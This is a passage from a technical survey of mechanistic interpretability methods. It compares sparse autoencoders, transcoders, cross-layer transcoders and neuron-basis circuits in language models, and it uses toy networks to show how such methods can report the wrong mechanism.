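Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At the same L0, inserting the transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than inserting the SAE, and the transcoder's advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the interpretable transcoder features.

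They then tried to work out what some features respond to without reading the texts that activate them. One feature in the ninth layer had connections leading back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations, and confirmed this when they read the texts, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Dunefsky and colleagues' most detailed case was a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied neuron by neuron in 2023. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky's team ran all 100 prompts of this form and looked for the features of a late MLP layer's transcoder that varied most in strength. An attention head in the previous layer carries the two-digit number to the final position. Each of the main features is active for starting years in a certain range, raising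 the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

To compare the transcoder's features with the layer's neurons, they kept only the most variable features or neurons and set the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to do as well. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, apparently because that feature raised the logits of all years about equally. The transcoder also never quite matched the original layer.

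The transcoder implements "greater than" as a set of separate rules, each with a range of years built in, which together produce roughly the right behaviour. None of them is a general comparison like a processor's "compare" instruction, which works on any two numbers. But a person can learn something from them that the layer's arithmetic doesn't show.

### Skip transcoders

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) extended the comparison and tried to fix a weakness in the design. When 32 features are active, a small change in the input can alter a transcoder's output along at most 32 directions. The original MLP layer can respond along many more. A skip transcoder makes up some of the difference with one extra matrix, W_skip, which applies to every input:

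ŷ = TopK(xW_enc + b_enc)W_dec + xW_skip + b_dec

To score interpretability, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature and then used the label to predict which texts would activate the feature. In the table, "detection" is the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would give 50, and "loss" is the percentage increase in the original model's prediction error when the dictionary replaces the real output. Values are listed in the order SAE, plain transcoder (if tested), skip transcoder.

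| Model | Active features | Detection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2, 78.7, 80.9 | 1.10, 1.23, 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2, 77.5, 81.1 | 0.79, 1.46, 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7, 83.8 | 0.49, 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7, 79.4 | 1.50, 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8, 79.6 | 1.60, 0.53 |

Transcoder features were easier to label in every model, but the plain transcoder degraded the model more than the SAE did in both Pythia-160M tests, unlike in Dunefsky and colleagues' experiments. This is not very surprising, because an SAE on the layer's output receives as input the same activations it has to reconstruct. Skip transcoders degraded the model least in all tests, but part of their success comes from W_skip, a dense matrix with no sparse features to label. Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to later work.

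None of these scores shows whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows the right ones for an ordinary language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, only eight of which could be active at a time. They trained a transcoder and an SAE with the same width and sparsity on one layer, and compared each neuron's true write direction with the closest one in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder had an advantage, since the layer had the same structure as a transcoder. Even so, 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so its features often didn't closely match the neurons' write directions.

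### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The largest project of this kind comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer n is

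ŷₙ = a₁W₁,ₙ + a₂W₂,ₙ + … + aₙWₙ,ₙ

where aₘ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer m, and Wₘ,ₙ contains their write directions for layer n. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

This design is useful because models often represent the same information in many layers. When the prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next layer. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. On one prompt, it reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. A shorter path is easier to read but may not be the one the model took. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that the method can turn a deep circuit into a sum of shallow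 ones.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. The research model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. Still, this result falls far short of the fifth opcode test, in which the decoded units run and reproduce the program.

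To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more closely fitted version, the local replacement model. They run the original model and record the attention proportions, the factors used to rescale the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction of it. They hold the first two fixed and add the third back as an error term at each layer and position. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds.

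An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The weight of each edge is the source's strength multiplied by its connection to the target, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edge weights. For the second row of the table for A, B and C, the graph would have an edge of weight 8 from A to C and one of weight −3 from B to C.

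One graph shows how the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and these feed a "say DAG" feature. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of some features in the original model. With attention frozen, this is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, so the informative results are the effects on features further downstream. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the later features for "say DA_", as the graph predicted.

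More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of removing the first. Small changes had similar effects in the local model and the original one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects diverged considerably over more layers. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for nearby steps and less so for long chains.

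### What the graphs leave out

Error terms affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any explanation traced back to one stops there. On average, the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with 235 features active per token. When the model refused a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the reason for the refusal.

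Freezing attention is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for operations. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The attribution graph shows only a path from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one, not how the model chose which word to copy. Attention does much of this selecting, just as the operand bits of a processor's "move" instruction select which register to copy from. Freezing attention therefore leaves the selection unexplained.

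The fixed connections between features hold for all inputs, so studying them could avoid the limits of a single prompt, but there are too many of them. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. In a sample of features from the research model, even many of the positive connections beyond the 99.9999th percentile joined features that never occurred together in about 150 million tokens of text, so those connections went unused.

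Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each connection by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on real text. This made the connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to understand. But some very weak connections then ranked near the top, so the ranking depended heavily on the text as well as the weights. They had more success in narrow domains. For example, most of the fixed connections among features active on two-digit addition problems made sense.

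### From representation to computation

With transcoders, researchers went from modelling what a network represents to modelling what it computes. Olah (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the field had "underappreciated what a radical change this was". In Olah's view, representations are easier to describe correctly. If SAE features are understandable and add up to the activation, they are a valid description of what it contains, even if they are awkward for explaining later steps. But a transcoder can have understandable features and a low error and still reach its output by a different method from the original layer, much as two sorting algorithms can return the same list.

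Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that SAE and transcoder features overlap a great deal, because both methods begin by encoding an input as a set of features. The features therefore don't divide neatly into representations captured by SAEs and computation captured by transcoders. They differ mainly in emphasis. If a layer deals mostly with word endings, a transcoder's features will tend to be about word endings, while an SAE's features also have to cover everything else in the activation.

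A transcoder feature's read direction and threshold detect a condition, and its write direction determines the feature's effect when that condition is met. Its label usually describes only the condition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, labels transcoder features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, and the detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison test only whether a label predicts when a feature is active. A feature labelled "Polish surname" might promote Polish first names, help to recognise a citation or suppress English spellings, and the label would not distinguish between these effects.

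Looking at examples can also make the two jobs hard to tell apart. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku to mean that a sum ends in 5. When they plotted its activity over every two-digit addition problem, they found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that the 5 was what came next in the text. The correct description is a rule with a condition and a result, rather than just a value.

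They could correct this mistake because addition has a small, complete list of cases, but most features have no such list. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, instead took labels from the weights, comparing a feature's read direction with the input tokens and its write direction with the output tokens. They ran the model to check that the input tokens activated the feature, but had no similar check for the output tokens. Their labels were at least as good as those from existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens, but the weights alone could be misleading for features that depend on context.

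Even when both of a feature's jobs are described correctly, the feature may be narrower than the operation a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature they found covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries split the job among even narrower features.

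## Two small networks in which transcoders report the wrong mechanism

Sorting programs show what can go wrong when a transcoder reaches the right output by a different method than the original network. Given the list 2, 3, 1, selection sort swaps the smallest number to the front, giving 1, 3, 2, then does the same for the second position, giving 1, 2, 3. Insertion sort builds up a sorted stretch from the left, so it leaves 2 and 3 alone and then moves 1 in front of them. Both programs return 1, 2, 3, but someone who mistook one for the other would be wrong about the list's state halfway through and about how long the program takes on a nearly sorted list.

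Mechanistic faithfulness means reproducing how a network computes its output, not only the output itself. It is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows the true mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues check it indirectly by comparing how the original and local models respond to small changes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another indirect check, which compares transcoders' scores in three cases. Researchers can give each transcoder the original model's activations, give it activations that already contain earlier transcoders' errors, or replace only one layer at a time. A replacement that exactly reproduced each layer's computation would score about the same in all three.

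A more direct test is to build a small network with a known mechanism, train a transcoder on it, and see whether the transcoder finds that mechanism.

### A feature for one repeated input

Olah used a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, with two ReLU neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If x₁ is 0.8, the first neuron outputs 0.8 and the second outputs 0. If x₁ is −0.8, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.8. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah replaced the usual L1 penalty, which had produced duplicate features, with one based on the tanh function. Because tanh levels off, the penalty for a strongly active feature is little more than for a moderately active one, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features.

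Olah then made 5% of the training data identical. The repeated input, p, was (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network still treated p like any other input, but the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributed

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It activates on p and writes p, and nothing in the network corresponds to it. The features for the first three numbers also changed so that they no longer activated on p.

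A simplified version with invented weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, so the datapoint feature's strength is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2. Suppose also that the feature for positive x₁ now reads x₁ − x₂ − x₃, and that the features for x₂ and x₃ have changed in the same way. The table gives the first three numbers of each vector.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
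|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

In the first row, the network uses three active neurons and the transcoder uses one active feature, so the sparsity penalty favours the transcoder's method. The transcoder can be badly wrong on inputs like those in the third row and still have a low average error in training, because such inputs are rare. If each number is nonzero 5% of the time, for instance, two or more of the first three are nonzero on about 0.7% of the ordinary inputs.

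To measure datapoint features, Olah took what each feature writes when the input is p and subtracted the largest of its first three numbers from its length in the direction of p. Negative results count as zero. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73 in that direction, so it scores 0.73. One that writes (1, 0, 0) has length 0.58, which is less than 1, so it scores zero. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. Without repetition or without the penalty, training did not favor them.

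A datapoint feature is correct if the network has memorised the input, as language models probably have with some texts. But a researcher who finds a transcoder feature for a widely copied passage cannot tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

The third opcode test requires a unit to have the same effect wherever it occurs. The network's own neurons pass this test, because the neuron for positive x₁ adds x₁ to y₁ whatever the other numbers are. The simplified transcoder's feature for x₁ fails, because its effect depends on x₂ and x₃. Someone who tested only the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network has no uniform operation here. So when a transcoder feature behaves inconsistently, the cause may be the transcoder rather than the model.

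### Matching the Jacobian

The last row of the table suggests a way to catch the error. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 should change only the first output, but in the transcoder it changes all three. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives saying how each output responds to a small change in each input, records this. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
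| y₁ | network 1, transcoder 1 | network 0, transcoder 1 | network 0, transcoder 1 |
| y₂ | network 0, transcoder 1 | network 1, transcoder 1 | network 0, transcoder 1 |
| y₃ | network 0, transcoder 1 | network 0, transcoder 1 | network 1, transcoder 1 |

Olah proposed adding the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the extra loss is 6 before weighting. The datapoint feature still reduces the number of active features by two, but it now adds this extra loss on every copy of p. In Olah's experiment, this "Jacobian matching" removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly off their correct directions.

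In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. It doesn't change when the weights change in ways that don't affect what the layer computes, such as reordering the neurons or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Comparing the Jacobian across inputs also shows which neurons are active together. Computing it in full would take a lot of computation, because for a layer that reads and writes vectors of 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma-2-2B, it has about 5.3 million entries for every token. Olah instead compared how the network and the transcoder respond to a change in one random direction at a time, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

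A transcoder could satisfy this penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has a strength of only 0.01 when x₁ is 1, so it adds almost nothing to the output or to an L1 penalty. But its derivative is 1, the same as that of a feature with no threshold and a strength of 1. Training could use many such features, especially ones with large weights, to correct the Jacobian while leaving the main features wrong. Olah notes that researchers on adversarial attacks have met a similar problem, in which models learn to manipulate their own gradients. The tanh penalty discourages this because it penalizes weak features more than L1 does, and a further penalty on each feature's contribution to the Jacobian might also help.

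A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model. If the model stores features in superposition, one feature might be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature activates, all ten neurons turn on, so the layer responds strongly to changes in that feature's direction and weakly to changes in about nine other directions, which come from the other features these neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched the whole Jacobian would have to reproduce these side effects. Olah therefore expects a better match to be an improvement only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point is. This makes it difficult to interpret a moderate mismatch in a real model, such as the one Shabalin and Piotrowski measured.

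### A two-step program becomes a lookup table

The second network exposes a different fault, which affects cross-layer transcoders. Lange and colleagues built it by hand for *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. True is +1 and false is −1. The first layer has four neurons:

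e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream. If a and d are true and b and c are false, the network computes e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The sums for f and g are both −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The second layer then computes i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the whole expression is true. If c is also true, it equals d, so h falls to 0 and i = 1 − 1 = 0.

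Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, none of its second-layer features activated, and eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel unwanted outputs.

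On the input traced above, the only active feature writes e and h to the first layer's output and i directly to the second layer's output. A researcher reading the transcoder would conclude that the network looks up the answer in one step, and that the second layer computes nothing new from e and h. This is false, because nothing writes i when the second-layer neuron is silenced. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network also had no error, but it captured the second step. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and activated only when both XORs were true.

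The shortcut is possible because a single layer can compute the whole expression. For example, ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) is 1 on the traced input and 0 on the other 15. Four rules like this one cover every case where the answer is true.

### How the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

Merging layers that repeat the same work, as in the chain of "Copenhagen" features, arguably describes the model better. Merging is a mistake if one layer computes something that a later layer turns into something else. The training objective measures only error and sparsity, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

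The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used for each active feature is

λ tanh(c × ‖W_dec‖ × a)

where a is the feature's strength, λ and c are constants, and W_dec is a single long vector that joins the feature's write directions for every layer. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of nine layers, its joined length is √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The tanh function then reduces the extra cost further. In a TopK transcoder, which limits only the number of active features, writing to more layers costs nothing at all.

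For the traced XOR input, a description that followed the network's own neurons would need one feature each for e, h and i, with a total length of 3. The shortcut needs one feature with a length of √3, or about 1.73. Both have zero error, so training favors the shortcut.

In other cases, a shortcut needs many more units, as shallow networks often do. If the program required ten XORs to be true instead of two, a network with the same two-step design would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for more complicated computations. However, cross-layer transcoders for language models have up to millions of features, and the penalty depends on how many are active at once, not on how many exist.

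Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's write direction separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers incurs the same penalty as nine features. A developer who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to, say, the next five layers. Training would then take much less compute, but a feature could still skip steps within that range.

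### Evidence from language models

If cross-layer transcoders for language models also take shortcuts, their early layers should have more active features than later ones. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, the numbers were similar across layers, so the activations alone do not explain the imbalance.

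They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on a few dozen prompts, measuring how much the features in each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. With the per-layer transcoders, the total contribution built up steadily through the model, but with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. Different groups had trained these transcoders, so the cross-layer design may not account for the whole difference.

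A newer experiment on a larger model found a milder effect. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They fixed the total at 360 active features per token, and the transcoder learned how to divide them among the layers. Most layers in the middle, where the MLP outputs are hardest to predict, had 12 to 14 active features, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 had 13.8, although its output is easy to predict, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the ability of early features to write to later layers while adding little to the number of active features. Since the middle layers still had the most active features, the transcoder evidently did not move all of the computation to the start.

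Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the weights of two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how much of each feature's output goes to later layers, and how closely the direction it reads matches a neuron in its own layer. In every layer, features that sent more of their output to later layers tended to match neurons less closely, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They call this result preliminary. A feature could also combine several neurons correctly without resembling any one of them.

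The most concrete example from a language model involves the MIT licence, a short text distributed with a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". The graph from the per-layer transcoders contains two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. Together they bring the probability of "sell" close to 100%. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. It has a "sell" feature and a feature for the commas in the list, which connect mostly to features in the first two layers. These either identify single tokens or are active on almost everything.

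The first graph implies that the model relies heavily on general grammar and uses its memory of the licence to make a correction, while the second implies that it recites a memorised text. Lange and colleagues found that the verb-list features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 without them. When they steered the features in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and it made a similar switch in a licence they had invented.

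These tests suggest that Gemma-2-2B uses something like the verb-list features outside the MIT licence. But as with function vectors, successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses these features to complete the licence. Lange and colleagues allow that the model may be using a lookup table, in which case the cross-layer graph is right and the per-layer transcoders show steps that the model does not perform. This is also only one example, and a critic could say that this particular dictionary happened to miss a feature.

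### Whether correct outputs are enough

Olah argues that per-layer transcoders are less worrying because each one has to predict the true change to the residual stream after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a method different from the original network's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. The absolute-value network shows that a per-layer transcoder can still use a different method.

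This defence does not work for cross-layer transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network matches the residual stream after both layers, but it computes both results from the original input instead of computing the second from the first. It is like a sorting program that sorts the whole list first and then fills in the expected intermediate lists.

The same case shows a gap in the fifth opcode test, which requires the decoded units to run and reproduce the program. If matching outputs is enough, the XOR transcoder passes on every valid input. It would also score the same under all three methods in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, because it has no errors to pass on. The scores for attribution graphs would not reveal the problem either. Zhuo and colleagues compare transcoders using one score that measures the share of influence on the output that passes only through features,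 not error terms, and a lookup table with no error gets a perfect score. The test is stricter for compiled programs, because an analyst can check that a reassembled file has the same bytes as the original.

Some critics of the XOR experiment have asked whether the unfaithfulness matters. One said that it is a concern only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. This is easy to do by hand with the four-rule version of the shortcut. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, but the largest of the four rules gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the shortcut outputs 0.

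One reply to the critics was that two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The difference matters to someone who plans to edit the network or monitor its intermediate steps, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs. For example, setting e to zero after the first layer changes the XOR network's answer on the traced input from 1 to 0. Under the transcoder's account, the answer would stay at 1 because the first-layer feature has already written i. The fifth test would be much harder to pass by a shortcut if it included changes like this to intermediate values.

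Ameisen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on their 18-layer research model, and neither design was clearly better. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the effects on later layers about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers.

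## Neurons and sparse weights as units of computation

A transcoder is a separate network with its own units, so it can produce the same output as the original MLP layer by a different method. The layer's own neurons avoid this problem because the network uses their read directions, nonlinearities and write directions every time it runs. A neuron is therefore the closest thing to an instruction that an ordinary network already contains.

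Researchers set neurons aside because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that is active on both "red" and "transparent". No short label fits such a neuron, so it is little use in an explanation. However, recent evidence suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too early.

### Reading a gated neuron

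Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, called "gate" and "up". Its activation is

a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose w_gate is (1, 0), w_up is (0, 1) and σ is the SiLU function, which Llama and Qwen use.

| Input | σ(w_gate · x) | w_up · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
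| (3, −2) | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| (−3, 2) | −0.14 | 2 | −0.3 |

The neuron is strongly active in two quite different situations, and its outputs in the two point in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count it as two units. One reads w_up + w_gate and covers positive activations, while the other reads w_up − w_gate and covers negative ones.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

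Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match in both directions is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In most transcoders, the matching features also form a distinct cluster, so the threshold does not divide a continuous range of similarities.

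They examined 13 publicly available transcoders. The table gives the share of active features in six of them that were neuron features at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% |

Across all 13, the share in the second half ranged from 14% to 59% and was above 50% in seven. With a threshold of 0.6 and a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model, it ranged from 38% to 83%. Neuron features make up a much smaller part of the dictionaries themselves, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features.

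The remaining features might still describe real structure that isn't visible in individual neurons. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately, so making the dictionary 30 times as wide added few dependable features beyond what the neurons offer.

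That result comes from TopK transcoders. JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, behaved differently. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the others. This is a serious gap in the case for neurons, because most of the publicly available transcoders they examined use JumpReLU.

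The Jacobians are clearer evidence for neurons. The cosine similarity between the Jacobian of Gemma 3 4B's layer 22 and its transcoder's was about 0.3. It was the same with the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 with only the other features. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the layer's most active neurons, with no transcoder, did as well or better. Features that contribute almost nothing to the match are unlikely to describe how the layer responds to its input, even if Olah was right to doubt that a perfect match is desirable.

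Some of these features may be mostly left over from random initialization. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the read directions of neuron features were roughly perpendicular to their random starting directions after training, so training had changed them completely. For the other features, the median similarity to the starting direction was 0.48, and many stayed above 0.8. The JumpReLU version again differed, since most of its active features moved far from their starting directions whether or not they matched a neuron.

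Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for this layer that write to the same part of the output. Removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. That suggests the 24 are artefacts, but accuracy fell much further when all 87 were removed than when only the 63 were, so the 24 may matter in combination with the others.

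### Matching the layer or matching the model

If so many features are copies of neurons, a researcher might use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept each layer's most active neurons on each token, between 32 and 128 of them, and set the rest to zero. This worked badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the remaining neurons predicted the layer's output less accurately than a constant average would have. They then trained a linear correction,

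ŷ = W_recon y + b

where y is the output of the remaining neurons. Multiplying by a fixed matrix only changes the direction that each neuron writes, so the units are still individual neurons.

With this correction, the neurons reproduced the model's final predictions more closely than transcoders did, but they were still worse at reproducing the layer's output. Both can be true because later layers do not use everything in that output. Suppose a layer outputs (4, 3) and later layers use only the first number. Approximating the output as (4, 0) gives a squared error of 9 but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Approximating it as (3, 3) changes the predictions, even though the squared error is only 1.

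A transcoder learns to reduce the error in every direction, including directions the model doesn't use, such as the by-products in Apollo Research's x² example. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But they trained the correction partly to match the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to match the layer's output. This difference could explain some of the neurons' advantage.

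### Where neurons fall short

Neurons are a weaker basis in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most 33% of the features in the first third of the layers, compared with at least 38% in the last third.

Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a further passage belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

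Single neurons fail most clearly at detecting two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Groups of eight neurons could detect the phrases well, so the information is present but spread across several neurons. Transcoder features did worse in Qwen 3 4B, where the figure was 21.7% with one training method and 2.6% with another. On another 113 classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment and programming languages, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single feature in every model.

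A transcoder can also separate the meanings of the neuron for "red" and "transparent". When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active together with one for colours in general and one for words that sound like "red", such as "ted". The strongest examples of one transcoder feature are all of "red". Its write direction is about 0.68 times that of the red/transparent neuron plus 0.38 times that of the colour neuron, with smaller contributions from two others. The feature therefore captures a meaning that none of these neurons captures on its own. This is one example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how often the model itself uses such combinations.

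### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a few neurons can account for a whole behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form ("have") to the wrong one ("has"). They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

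(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average preference for the correct verb, C is the model with only the circuit intact, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed. If these preferences are 3.6 for C, 4 for M and 0 for ∅, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score measures how much of the preference survives when the circuit itself is fixed and everything else runs normally. Ideally none does.

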